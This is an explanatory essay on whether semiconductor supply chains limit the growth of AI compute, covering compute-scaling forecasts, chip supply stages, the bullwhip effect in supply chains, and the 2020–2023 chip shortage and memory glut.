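# Do semiconductor supply chains limit how fast AI can scale?

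## What it would mean for chip supply to cap AI growth

AI compute is the processing power of the chips that train and run artificial intelligence. The world adds more of it each year than the year before, and AI systems have improved as it has grown. Nearly all of it comes from one supply chain with very few firms. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly every leading-edge AI chip. Three companies make most of the specialised memory those chips use, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

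People disagree about whether this chain can hold AI back. Those who think it can point to how narrow it is, its long lead times (the time between ordering something and having it in use), and the chip industry's swings between shortage and glut. These swings happen partly because fluctuations in orders grow as they pass up the chain. Those who doubt it point out that the output of AI compute has kept multiplying through the recent shortages. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it comes from the word "cap", which can refer to several quite different limits.

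### Compute, software and capability

Chips matter because AI systems trained with more compute, electricity and data have consistently performed better, as Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes.

Researchers also keep finding software methods that get the same performance from less compute, and these gains multiply the gains from more chips. AI could keep advancing through a chip shortage if this progress didn't depend on hardware, but finding better methods takes experiments that run on the same chips.

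Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned this into a small model. Their measure of capability is the time horizon, a metric from the evaluation organisation METR: the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes on half of its attempts. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. In the model, time horizon $Y$ depends on training compute $C$ multiplied by an algorithmic factor $A$, so that $Y = F(AC)$, and an algorithm twice as efficient has the same effect as twice the compute. The factor $A$ improves according to

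$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda},$$

where $E$ is the compute that goes into experiments, $\lambda$ sets how much extra experiments help, and $\beta$ sets how much harder new ideas become to find as the software gets better. Once this process settles down, $A$ grows at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of $E$. Compute therefore enters twice, through the training run and through the experiments behind the software, and the growth rate of the time horizon comes out proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute growth halves, a seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen months.

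The model predicts a straight line between the logarithm of training compute and the logarithm of time horizon for models that share the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes. One common slope accounted for about 91% of the variation within the groups, and about 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model's training used its compute. The line flattens somewhat at the top, and the authors do not consider the test decisive. They then fed in OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows around 2028. Agents that complete month-long tasks half the time arrived in 2033 instead of 2029. (The slowdown there comes from a budget, so the exercise tells us what slower compute growth would cost, whatever the cause.)

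All of this assumes that experimental compute limits software progress, as the paper acknowledges. An appendix adds research labour to the equation, and software can then keep improving while compute slows, provided that labour grows fast enough. The number of human researchers can't multiply every year, but AI systems that do research might supply the labour. Growth in AI capability would then depend less on growth in chip supply, or not at all. The model excludes this case, which the paper calls a software-only singularity. A limit on chips therefore limits AI only to the extent that software progress, which the paper puts at about 3.5× a year, needs more chips to continue.

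### From a design to a running data centre

Making an AI chip starts with design, which produces a set of files. Designing a cutting-edge chip takes a year or longer at companies with tens of thousands of employees, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Nvidia dominates this stage. Its chips provided over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Google's TPUs were the next largest group by volume.

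The design files go to a fab, a factory that makes chips on thin discs of very pure silicon called wafers, typically 300 millimetres across. Processors made with the most advanced processes are called leading-edge logic, and TSMC makes nearly all of those used for AI. It needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools to print the finest layers, and ASML is the only supplier of these tools.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips, comes from separate factories, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip. Buyers want so much of it because the processor has to read a language model's parameters out of memory again at every step as the model writes its answer. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) analyzed the timing for one large open model and found that, at this stage, memory delays the chips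 far more than arithmetic does.

Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory on a common base. TSMC dominates here as well, with a process it calls CoWoS.

Contract manufacturers, the largest of which is Taiwan's Foxconn, assemble finished chip packages into servers. In Nvidia's recent systems, a single rack links 72 packages.

The last stage is the data centre, which has to supply power, cooling and network connections before the chips can be used. The American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

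Every chip needs all of these stages, so output grows only as fast as the slowest one. Extra processors, for example, are useless without memory to go with them. A large expansion at another stage can therefore add nothing to AI compute that year, while a modest expansion at the slowest stage can add a lot.

### How fast AI compute is growing

To add up different chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments from the five largest designers, converts them to H100-equivalents. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

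The unit is based on chips' rated specifications, and the choice of unit affects the estimated growth rate. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares it with a measure of how much work the chips do when they run AI agents. Capacity grew 4.6× in a year by that measure, compared with 2.6× in 8-bit operations.

The stock of AI compute is all the AI computing power installed in the world, and the flow is what chipmakers add in a given period. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated the flow from the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, and found that it had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. It had grown roughly 6× in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100. The data since 2024 hint at a further slowdown, but Epoch AI cautions that this is not statistically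 significant. It may only be a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the quarter that ended in July.

Epoch AI earlier estimated that "total available computing capacity" has grown 3.3× a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. Despite the wording, this is growth in the flow of chips rather than the stock, because the regression uses the H100-equivalents sold in each quarter. The estimate doesn't conflict with the 2.5× figure, because its window includes the 2023 surge and the window for 2.5× starts after it.

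For the stock itself, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that it tripled during 2025, while the compute newly installed that year was 2.7× the previous year's. The rates differ because they compare different things. The growth of the flow compares this year's additions with last year's. The growth of the stock depends on how this year's additions compare with everything already there:

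$$\frac{S_t}{S_{t-1}} = 1 + \frac{F_t}{S_{t-1}},$$

where $S$ is the stock and $F$ the flow, leaving aside chips that go out of service. After a surge, the additions are large next to the old stock, and the stock goes on growing quickly for a while even as the flow slows. If the flow keeps to a steady rate, the stock's growth drifts towards the same rate.

Epoch AI's reference figure for the end of 2025 is 16 million H100-equivalents in operation. If that was triple the stock a year earlier, the stock grew by about 10.7 million in 2025. The table projects the stock forward under two assumptions about annual additions, with its growth over the previous year in brackets.

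| Yearly additions after 2025 | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow 2.5× a year | 16 million | 43 million (2.7×) | 109 million (2.6×) |
| Stay at the 2025 level | 16 million | 27 million (1.7×) | 37 million (1.4×) |

If chip factories never expanded again, their output would still more than double the stock of AI chips in use within two years. Even if annual additions fell by half, the stock would grow by a third in 2026. The size of the starting stock is uncertain because it assumes that chips enter use one quarter after they are sold. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the starting date, but only about 12 million would have been in use if the gap were two quarters.

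The flow also reflects both the number of chips and how powerful each one is. Venkat Somala and Josh You found in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while their combined computing power doubled because the mix had shifted to more powerful models. Across the industry, performance per chip has risen about 1.6× a year since 2015. That pace may not last, because part of it came from doing arithmetic with shorter numbers, and Epoch AI judges that little more can be gained that way.

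One developer's compute can also grow faster than the world's if the developer takes a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's compute had been growing about 4× a year while the world's tripled. At those rates, a 20% share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five, after which the leading developers' compute could grow no faster than the supply chain's output. A slowdown in world supply could therefore take several years to affect the most capable models.

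### Four things called a cap

A shortage, which people often call a cap, means that buyers want more than suppliers can deliver at the going price. It can happen while supply is growing very fast. Epoch AI's study of the compute crunch estimates that the world's capacity to run models is growing about 3.4× a year, while demand for their output is growing about 10×. That gap is likely to cause high prices and rationing, and it pushes developers to serve smaller, more efficient models, but it isn't evidence that supply has reached a limit. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026 and that its customers were still asking for more supply.

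If chip output stalls while prices rise, supply is probably the limit, but if prices fall, buyers have run short of money or of uses for the chips. A shortfall in demand is plausible, with AI capital spending approaching $1 trillion a year.

A hard cap is a limit that no price or effort can lift within a stated period. The period has to be part of the claim because nearly every stage of chipmaking is a hard cap over three months, when nobody can build a fab, but hardly any stage is over fifteen years. Within a given period, chip supply might cap four separate things.

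The most drastic cap would be a limit on the total amount of AI compute in the world. Constant chip output eventually leads to such a limit because chips wear out. If factories make 10 million H100-equivalents a year and each chip lasts five years, they can sustain a stock of at most 50 million. Evidence of this limit would be that new chips were only replacing retired ones, or that the supply of something all installed chips use, such as electricity, had stopped growing. The chip data are nowhere near the first condition, since retirements are still so small next to new shipments that Epoch AI leaves them out of its totals.

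A maximum flow limits how much factories can produce in a given year. It is the easiest of the four to count. The evidence for it is an inventory of the clean rooms, lithography tools and memory lines that can exist by that year, along with the number of wafers each AI chip uses. Output should also stay flat while prices rise. The stock can still grow for years under a maximum flow, as in the second row of the table. If the limit applies to wafers, the limit on compute still rises with each better generation of chips.

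Alternatively, the chain might have a maximum yearly growth rate, no matter how much customers offer to pay. Output should then grow at a similar rate in booms and slumps. So far, growth has looked less steady. The flow grew 6× in one year and about 2.5× in later ones, and TPU shipments doubled within a quarter. But TSMC and the memory makers also supply phones, cars and game consoles, and AI can take over capacity from those products faster than manufacturers can build more. That reserve shrinks as AI's share of output rises, so a growth limit that had no visible effect in 2023 could start to constrain AI later.

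Finally, chip supply could delay compute without preventing it from arriving. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues for something close to this. Developers prefer to scale in steps of perhaps 10×, checking after each one whether the next is worth paying for. A step used to take a contract to rent chips, but now it involves new data centres and more fab capacity. Each step therefore takes longer, and compute grows more slowly without reaching a fixed limit.

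Over a year or two, a one-time delay in chip supply is hard to tell apart from a lower growth rate, but the two diverge with time. Suppose demand would raise chip output 2.5× a year. After a single one-year setback, output would be 40% of what it would otherwise have been on any given date, but it would stay exactly one year behind. If the supply chain can manage only 2× a year, the output due in year five arrives about 1.6 years late, and the output due in year ten arrives more than three years late. A delay that keeps growing while buyers are still bidding up prices would indicate a limit on growth itself.

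## How order swings grow along a supply chain

Chipmakers plan their output and new factories around the orders they receive, which can be a poor guide to what final customers want. In many supply chains, orders vary more than final demand, and the variation grows with each step away from the customer. Procter & Gamble named this the bullwhip effect after its executives examined orders for Pampers. Babies used diapers at a steady rate, but distributors' orders fluctuated, and P&G's orders to suppliers such as 3M fluctuated even more (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, 1997). Letzing's *What's the 'bullwhip effect'* treated the 2021 chip shortage as another case.

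In 1958 Jay Forrester published simulations of production and distribution systems in which orders and output fluctuated more the further a firm was from the final customer. John Sterman tested this on people in 1989 with the "beer game", in which four players each run one stage of a beer supply chain. They can't consult each other, and each sees only the orders that arrive from the neighbouring stage. The variance of orders grew from stage to stage. Sterman attributed this to the players, who tended to forget beer they had ordered but not yet received, and so ordered more.

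Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang thought this was only part of the explanation. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997), a mathematical companion to their diaper article, showed that perfectly rational firms would produce the same swings. Training will help if the swings come from players' mistakes, but if their orders make sense given what they know, the swings will continue until somebody changes the information, the contracts or the lead times.

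### Four reasons for sensible firms to order unevenly

Lee and colleagues imagine a shop that doesn't use past sales to forecast. Its supplier can always deliver after a fixed delay, placing an order costs nothing, and the price never changes. Under these conditions, the shop orders each week exactly what it sold the week before. Dropping the conditions one at a time gives four causes of the bullwhip effect.

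The condition on forecasting is the first to fail. Suppose that half of any rise in demand carries over into the next week. When sales are 10 units above normal, the shop orders 15 above normal, 10 to replace the extra units sold and 5 to build up stock for the busier week it now expects. The next week, sales are 5 above normal and falling, so the shop needs less stock than before and orders only 2.5 above normal. Orders to the supplier therefore rise more than sales did and fall more sharply. If the supplier forecasts from these orders, its own orders will swing more widely again.

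Longer lead times make this worse, because the shop has to cover more weeks of expected sales. Let $\rho$ be the share of a change in demand that carries over into the next period and $v$ the delivery delay in periods. The result of Lee and colleagues then rearranges to

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{orders})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{demand})} = 1 + \frac{2\rho\,(1-\rho^{v+1})(1-\rho^{v+2})}{1-\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the ratio is 1.75 when delivery is immediate and 2.64 when delivery takes two periods. The ratio approaches 3 as the delay grows.

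Firms also batch their orders to save on paperwork and freight. A buyer that uses 100 units a week may order 400 every fourth week, so the supplier receives weekly orders of 400, 0, 0 and 0. Four such buyers would give the supplier a steady 400 a week if each ordered in a different week, but companies tend to run their planning software at the same time of the month. Some manufacturers receive more than 70% of a month's orders in its last week.

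Price changes have a similar effect. Buyers stock up when they expect a discount to end, then order nothing until the extra stock is gone.

### Rationing and phantom orders

The remaining cause is shortage, and it matters most for chips. When a supplier can't fill every order, it often divides its supply among customers in proportion to their orders. Suppose a factory can make only 100 chips, and it has two buyers who each need 100. If both order what they need, each gets 50. If one orders 200 instead, its share rises to 67 and the other's falls to 33. The other buyer then has a reason to order 200 as well, which puts both back at 50. Orders now total 400 chips, although the buyers still need only 200.

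The risk of receiving everything they asked for keeps buyers from ordering still more. Lee and colleagues proved that when output is uncertain and the supplier rations in proportion to orders, each buyer's best order is larger than it would be with unlimited supply. Suppose two buyers order from a factory that is equally likely to make only 100 chips or to fill any order, and a missing chip costs a buyer eight times as much as a surplus one. If both order 200, ordering one more chip would bring a buyer an extra eighth of a chip in a shortage and one unwanted chip otherwise. Because a missing chip costs eight times as much, the gain and the loss are equal, and neither buyer wants to change its order. If a surplus chip cost half as much, both would order 400. If they could cancel for free, their orders would have no upper limit.

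In this example, outstanding orders total 400 chips while buyers fear a shortage. Orders drop to 200 once the fear passes, even though the buyers' actual need for chips has not changed.

Orders that exceed real need in this way are called phantom orders, and Lee and colleagues collected several cases. Computer makers who expected memory chip shortages in the 1980s repeatedly placed duplicate orders with several suppliers, bought from whichever delivered first and cancelled the rest. When Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer, it couldn't tell how much of the surge in orders was genuine. Many resellers cancelled when the rationing ended, and the excess stock and capacity cost HP millions of dollars. Motorola ran short of mobile phones in two successive Christmas seasons, so distributors over-ordered towards the end of 1994. The company reported record earnings for that quarter,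 but its shares fell almost 10% once investors realised the distributors still had the phones in stock.

A supplier can ration by past sales instead of current orders, as General Motors did with its dealers, so that buyers gain nothing by inflating their orders. But this favours established buyers over fast-growing ones, which would be a drawback in a market where demand is shifting quickly.

### How much each stage adds

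*Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (Chen, Drezner and colleagues, 2000) calculates how much order variation comes from forecasting and lead times alone. In the simplest case of its model, customer demand varies randomly around a fixed average, independently from one period to the next. The retailer doesn't know the average, so it estimates it from demand over the last $p$ periods. It then orders enough to cover estimated demand over the lead time of $L$ periods.

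The same four researchers give the derivation in a book chapter, *The Bullwhip Effect*. Leaving out safety stock, the order in period $t$ is

$$q_t = \left(1+\frac{L}{p}\right)D_{t-1} - \frac{L}{p}\,D_{t-p-1},$$

where $D$ is demand. The newest observation pushes the order up by more than its own size, because it also raises the estimate for every period of the lead time. The observation that has just dropped out of the average pulls the order down. Since the two demands are independent, their variances add:

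$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{orders})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{demand})} \ge 1 + \frac{2L}{p} + \frac{2L^2}{p^2}.$$

The expression is a lower bound because safety stock adds more variation. The derivation assumes the retailer can return surplus goods for free, which is unrealistic, but the researchers' simulations suggest this makes little difference.

With a lead time of two periods and an average over four periods, the bound is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the variance of orders is at least 2.5 times the variance of demand. If demand is normally 100 and rises to 120 for a single period, the retailer orders 130 in the next period and 90 four periods after that.

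In a longer chain, the growth in order swings depends on what each stage can see. Simchi-Levi's lecture slides, *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*, cover two cases. If each stage sees only the orders of the stage below, the stages' variance ratios multiply. If the retailer shares its forecast with every stage, the lead times add up instead, and the total goes into the formula once. With a lead time of two periods at every stage and forecasts averaged over four periods, the variance of orders relative to final demand is as follows.

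| Stage | Each stage sees only the orders below it | All stages see final demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 5 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 8.5 |

A variance 15.6 times as large means a standard deviation about four times as large, so if demand at the shop typically strays 10% from its average, orders at the third stage stray about 40%. Sharing the demand data with every stage removes nearly half of the variance at the third stage. The rest remains even if all stages also forecast in the same way, because each still has its own lead time to cover.

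Averaging demand over twelve periods instead of four lowers the ratio for one stage from 2.5 to about 1.4. However, a firm that uses a longer average is slower to notice real growth in demand. It could also estimate the growth rate, but Chen and colleagues found that this makes orders more variable, even when demand isn't growing. The extra variation depends on how strongly the firm reacts to each new sign of growth. A supplier to a fast-growing market therefore has to choose between forecasts that lag demand and forecasts that make its orders more variable.

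### Demand with momentum

*The Bullwhip* (Leng, Liu and colleagues, 2024; latest draft August 2026) presents an economic model in which production time alone causes a bullwhip effect, without any forecasting mistakes or stock management. Firms in the model must commit to their inputs some periods before they use them. A supplier whose output takes three quarters to reach the final product must therefore decide on production three quarters ahead. It responds to the demand it expects three quarters from now, and today's demand matters only as evidence of that future demand.

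The effect of a change in demand then depends on the path that people expect it to follow. In one kind of shock, demand jumps and then fades, so that after $k$ periods a share $\rho^k$ of the jump remains. In the other kind, which economists call hump-shaped, a rise today signals a larger rise to come before demand settles down, and the expected effect after $k$ periods is $(k+1)\rho^k$. Leng and colleagues connect shocks of this kind with habits, fads and the slow adoption of new products. In a simple chain where each stage takes one period, a supplier $k$ stages up responds to a fading shock by

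$$(\rho\beta)^k$$

and to a hump-shaped one by

$$(k+1)(\rho\beta)^k,$$

where $\beta$, slightly below one, discounts future income and the seller of the final good responds by 1.

With $\rho\beta = 0.9$, the first three suppliers up the chain respond to a fading shock by 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, and to a shock with momentum by 1.8, 2.43 and 2.92. The response to momentum eventually shrinks further up the chain, because very distant suppliers look beyond the peak in demand. At 0.9 it is largest eight or nine stages up, at almost 3.9. Leng and colleagues estimate a lower persistence for US manufacturing, with $\rho$ at 0.829 per quarter, which puts the peak response at about 2.2, for suppliers a year away from the final sale.

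This disagrees with the forecasting model of Lee and colleagues, in which any persistent rise in demand makes orders swing more than demand, even if the rise fades steadily. The shop above, for example, ordered 15 in response to a fading rise of 10. The models differ because the shop tops up its stock, while the firms in the newer model make goods for fixed delivery dates. Evidence from industries where rises in demand tend to fade can therefore distinguish the two accounts.

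Leng and colleagues tested their mechanism with US manufacturing data for 1972 to 2019. They split 25 industries that sell mainly to consumers, including car making and brewing, by how much momentum their demand showed. In the supply chains of the industries with more momentum, an unexpected rise in the consumer industry led to larger responses among its suppliers, though the amplification faded among the most distant ones. In the other group, amplification was weak or absent. They take this as evidence that their mechanism is at work but don't claim that it rules out other mechanisms.

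In the estimated model, shocks with momentum account for 75% of the volatility in these supply chains on average, ranging from 26% for sugar and confectionery to nearly 100% for navigational and medical instruments. If all demand shocks had momentum, but demand itself were no more volatile, supply-chain volatility would rise by 155.5%. It would fall by 61.9% if all demand shocks faded steadily.

The 75% is a share only of the volatility that the model traces to consumer demand, so it leaves out fires, droughts, export bans and other direct disruptions to supply. The estimate has also changed a lot between drafts. Leng and colleagues put it at 47.6% in March 2025. Their counterfactuals gave results in the same direction in both drafts, so the direction looks more reliable than the exact number.

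### Does the effect show up in the data?

Many of the famous examples come from companies that had noticed a problem, which makes them a biased sample. In 2007, Gérard Cachon, Taylor Randall and Glen Schmidt looked for this amplification in 75 US industries and found that retail industries generally didn't show it, nor did most manufacturing industries. Overall, 39 of the 75 industries amplified demand when seasonal variation was included, compared with 61 when it was removed. Firms can plan for seasonal changes. They know that Christmas is coming, for example, so they can spread production over the months before it.

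*Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray and Mendelson, 2012) uses data on individual companies. Industry totals can hide swings in companies' orders, because large orders placed in different weeks partly cancel out. At about two-thirds of the 4,689 public US companies studied between 1974 and 2008, purchases from suppliers varied more than sales to customers. The amplification averaged 15.8% of the variance of demand, with a median of 6.7%. The average was a third lower in 1995–2008 than in the two decades before.

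The effect is real, but it is much smaller at the typical firm than in the textbook example. A chain of three average firms would raise the variance by about 55%, compared with the roughly fifteenfold increase in the table above. Firms also differed from one another by much more than the average effect, and 35% of them didn't amplify demand at all.

Bray and Mendelson offer a reason for the spread. A firm can let its orders follow demand closely to keep its stock at the right level, which makes sense if surpluses and shortages are expensive. It can instead keep its orders steady and let stock absorb the changes, which makes sense if uneven production is expensive. Chip factories are expensive even when idle, so one might expect chipmakers to prefer steady production.

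The limited evidence on the industry points the other way. In *Cash-Flow Bullwhip Effect in the Semiconductor Industry*, Patil and Prabhu (2021) studied 238 companies from 2010 to 2020 and found an average bullwhip measure of 2.77. If this is the usual ratio of variances, it is far above the 1.16 or so that Bray and Mendelson's average implies. Companies with longer procurement lead times had larger values, as the theory predicts, and larger companies had smaller ones. A few extreme cases can greatly raise an average across many small firms, so 2.77 is probably a poor guide to a company as large as TSMC.

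### Do bigger swings mean less output?

For the growth of AI compute, the average level of orders matters more than their steadiness, and most of the mechanisms above don't change the average. When demand rose from 100 to 120 and then fell back, the retailer ordered 130 and then 90, for a total of 220, the same as total demand over the two periods. Lee and colleagues proved that batching also changes the variance of orders without changing their average. In the model of Leng and colleagues, the swings are even efficient. A planner in charge of the whole economy would choose them too, because distant suppliers should raise production before a peak that everyone can foresee.

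Swings in orders can lower average output once production hits a ceiling. Suppose orders alternate between 60 and 140, and a factory can make 100. If customers won't wait and the factory can't build up stock, it sells 60 and then 100, an average of 80. With steady orders of 100, it would sell 100. If customers wait or the factory builds stock in slow periods, it loses no sales. Chips keep well, but AI chips go out of date quickly. Going by the industry's past pace, after a year on the shelf they would compete with chips perhaps 1.6 times as powerful, so chipmakers have some reason not to make them before they have a buyer.

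Swings can also leave factories with too much of one part and too little of another. Suppose the supplies of processors and memory are each enough for 100 AI chips a quarter on average, but alternate between 80 and 120, with one high when the other is low. Factories can then finish only 80 chips a quarter unless someone stores the surplus.

The largest effect of order swings is probably on how much capacity suppliers build. In Bray and Mendelson's model, a firm sets its capacity above or below its average order by a margin that grows with the standard deviation of orders. If missing capacity costs the firm more than idle capacity does, it builds above the average, so bigger swings lead to more capacity. If idle capacity costs more, it builds below the average, and bigger swings lead to less. For example, if idle capacity costs three times as much as missing capacity and orders average 100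 units, the firm builds 87 units of capacity when the standard deviation is 20 and 73 when it is 40. In the model the firm can buy the rest from outside, so customers still get their goods. But if nobody else can make the part, the firm's average output can't exceed the capacity it has built.

A chipmaker pays for its own empty factories, while customers who go without chips bear much of the cost of a shortage. So volatile orders may well make chipmakers cautious about building more, which would hold back AI compute for years, even though no single swing lasts that long.

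Phantom orders can also increase the supply of chips, because suppliers who believe them build too much capacity, as HP did, and the extra factories remain after the orders have gone. The glut hurts suppliers' profits and can also make them too cautious about expanding later. Lee and colleagues describe how IBM launched a popular personal computer in 1994, a year after it had been stuck with too much stock. Some analysts thought the earlier surplus had led IBM to plan production too conservatively. Resellers worried about running short and raised their orders, and IBM couldn't tell how much of the increase reflected real demand.

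Buyers can ease this problem by committing to orders in advance, which makes them bear some of the cost of idle capacity. Lee and colleagues describe a common contract in which the buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery. The buyer may change it by up to 30% four weeks later and by up to 15% four weeks after that, when the order becomes binding. This schedule suits an existing factory, but a chipmaker deciding whether to build a new one would need a commitment that lasts for years.

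## What happened in the chip shortage and glut of 2020–2023

Most carmakers had made no such commitments when the pandemic closed their plants and showrooms in the spring of 2020. They expected a long slump and cut their chip orders. Meanwhile, people working and studying at home bought laptops and monitors, and cloud companies added servers. To meet this demand, chipmakers used the capacity that carmakers had given up. Car sales recovered in the second half of the year, sooner than most manufacturers had planned.

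In September 2021 the US Department of Commerce asked chipmakers and their customers about the causes of the shortage. More than 150 replied, including nearly every major producer, and the department summarised their answers in *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* in January 2022. Fabs had run at over 90% of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021. A fab at 90% can raise its output by at most a ninth, and by less in practice because machines have to stop for maintenance. Carmakers who wanted their old volumes back therefore had to wait.

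In the meantime buyers used up their stocks. For the chips they found hardest to get, the median buyer held 40 days' supply in 2019 and less than five days' in 2021. A two-week closure at a plant in Asia could then stop an assembly line in the United States. (Buyers picked the chips that gave them the most trouble, so stocks of chips in general were probably less depleted.)

In May 2021, the consulting firm AlixPartners forecast that the shortage would reduce that year's vehicle production by 3.9 million. It raised the forecast to 7.7 million in September in *Shortages related to semiconductors to cost the auto industry $210 billion* (2021). EP&T Magazine's *Semi shortages costing the auto industry $210B* (2021) attributes this partly to COVID-19 lockdowns in Malaysia, where many chips are packaged and tested. Carmakers had also used up their reserves. "The barrel is empty, there's nothing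 left to scrape," an AlixPartners director said in an interview published in The Japan Times (2021). The US Department of Commerce later put the year's shortfall at nearly 8 million cars.

By AlixPartners' figures, carmakers lost about $27,000 in revenue for each car they couldn't build, often because they lacked a chip that sold for a few dollars. A carmaker in that position has a strong incentive to order more chips than it needs.

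### Longer waits and bigger orders

The average lead time for chips, normally 12 to 15 weeks according to Digital Trends, reached 17 weeks in April 2021. Bloomberg's *Chip Crisis in 'Danger Zone' as Wait Times Reach New Record* (2021) reported that this was the longest since the American trading firm Susquehanna Financial Group began keeping records in 2017. Susquehanna's analyst Christopher Rolland warned that waits like these often lead customers into "bad behavior" such as double ordering. Evertiq's *Chip lead times increased in April* also quotes his suspicion that the industry was beginning to ship more than customers needed.

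Waits kept lengthening for another year. In February 2022 the average was 26.2 weeks overall and 35.7 weeks for microcontrollers, the small processors that run things like car windows and brakes, according to the trade site SemiMedia (2022). The overall average peaked at 27.1 weeks in May, according to BNN Bloomberg. Some products from Texas Instruments, a large maker of analog chips, took a year or more to arrive. The contract manufacturer Jabil told customers that Texas Instruments had sold most of its 2022 capacity and wanted forecasts 78 weeks ahead.

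Long waits make orders more volatile even when no buyer exaggerates its needs. By the formula of Chen and colleagues, if a buyer forecasts from the last 26 weeks of demand, the variance of its orders is at least 2.5 times that of its demand when the wait is 13 weeks, and at least 5.2 times when the wait is 27 weeks.

### The turn in 2022

By the middle of 2022, many people who wanted a new computer had bought one, and inflation was leaving households with less to spend. In the quarter that ended in July, Nvidia's sales of gaming chips fell 44% from the previous quarter, as its partners sold less and ran down their stock. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results* records a $1.22 billion charge for inventory. About $570 million was for goods the company already had, and about $650 million was for goods it had promised to buy but no longer expected to sell, along with penalties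 for cancelling orders and leaving suppliers' capacity unused.

Nvidia told investors that the charges came from commitments it had made "during the time of severe component shortages", according to a transcript on CapEdge. Its outstanding commitments to suppliers had risen from $4.8 billion to $9.2 billion in a year, which it attributed to longer lead times. Write-downs for the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 totaled $2.17 billion, according to Game Industry Library.

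This looks a lot like the phantom-order story, but Nvidia had also misjudged demand from cryptocurrency miners, who had been buying its gaming chips. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia Q2 FY23 results* notes that this was the second time the company had misjudged that market. Nvidia admitted that it couldn't measure how much of the fall came from miners.

The write-off came when the average wait for a chip was still close to its peak, so gaming chips were piling up while carmakers were short of microcontrollers. Waits shortened slowly at first. In September 2022 the average wait fell by four days, the largest drop in years, to 26.3 weeks, SemiMedia reported.

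World chip sales rose from about $440 billion in 2020 to $556 billion in 2021 and a record $574 billion in 2022, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. Sales then fell 8.2% to $527 billion in 2023. Shilov (2024), in *Global Semiconductor Sales Hit $526.8 Billion in 2023*, attributes the weak first half of that year to inventory corrections, meaning that customers used up the chips they had instead of ordering more.

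### The memory slump of 2023

Memory makers had a much worse year than the 8.2% suggests. Ordinary memory chips from different companies are close substitutes and sell at a market price, so in a glut the makers sell fewer chips, and at lower prices.

Samsung's chip division lost a record 14.88 trillion won (about $11 billion) in 2023, as NECN reported, after a profit of over 23 trillion won the year before. SK hynix (2024) reported that its revenue fell 27% in 2023 and that it had an operating loss of 7.73 trillion won (nearly $6 billion). KED Global's *SK Hynix swings to profit; sees 60% surge in HBM demand* reports that 3.4 trillion won of that loss came in the first quarter. Micron (2023) reported revenue of $15.5 billion, half that of the year before, and a net loss of $5.8 billion for the fiscal year that ended in August 2023.

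These losses total roughly $23 billion at the three companies that also make nearly all of the world's HBM. The sum is rough because Micron's figure is a net loss and Samsung's division also makes processors. By June 2023, Micron was cutting the number of wafers it started by close to 30%.

### How much of this was order amplification?

Order amplification seems to explain the glut better than it explains the shortage. Nvidia's commitments and the speed with which customers stopped ordering in late 2022 both fit the theory closely. Micron's revenue halved, although the world's use of memory very likely fell by much less. Falling prices explain part of the difference, and customers using up their stocks explains much of the rest.

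Other causes of the shortage look at least as large as phantom orders, including real growth in demand. Buyers who responded to the Commerce Department reported median demand as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019. That figure may include phantom orders, since buyers who want more chips have some reason to overstate their needs. World chip sales are better evidence, because phantom orders would have disappeared by 2023, after customers had worked off their excess. Sales that year were still about 20% above 2020, though higher prices account for some of the increase.

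Inventory figures support the same conclusion. In 2021, buyers had less than five days' supply of the scarcest chips. Their stocks would have grown if they had been receiving far more of these chips than they used, so any orders beyond what they needed were still unfilled.

Events unrelated to orders also cut supply. A winter storm shut chip plants in Texas in February 2021, and a month later a fire stopped production at a factory owned by Renesas, a Japanese chipmaker that supplies carmakers. American trade restrictions added to the shortage. The Chinese company Huawei stockpiled chips in 2020 before new rules cut it off from its suppliers, and limits on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, pushed some of its customers towards fabs that were already full.

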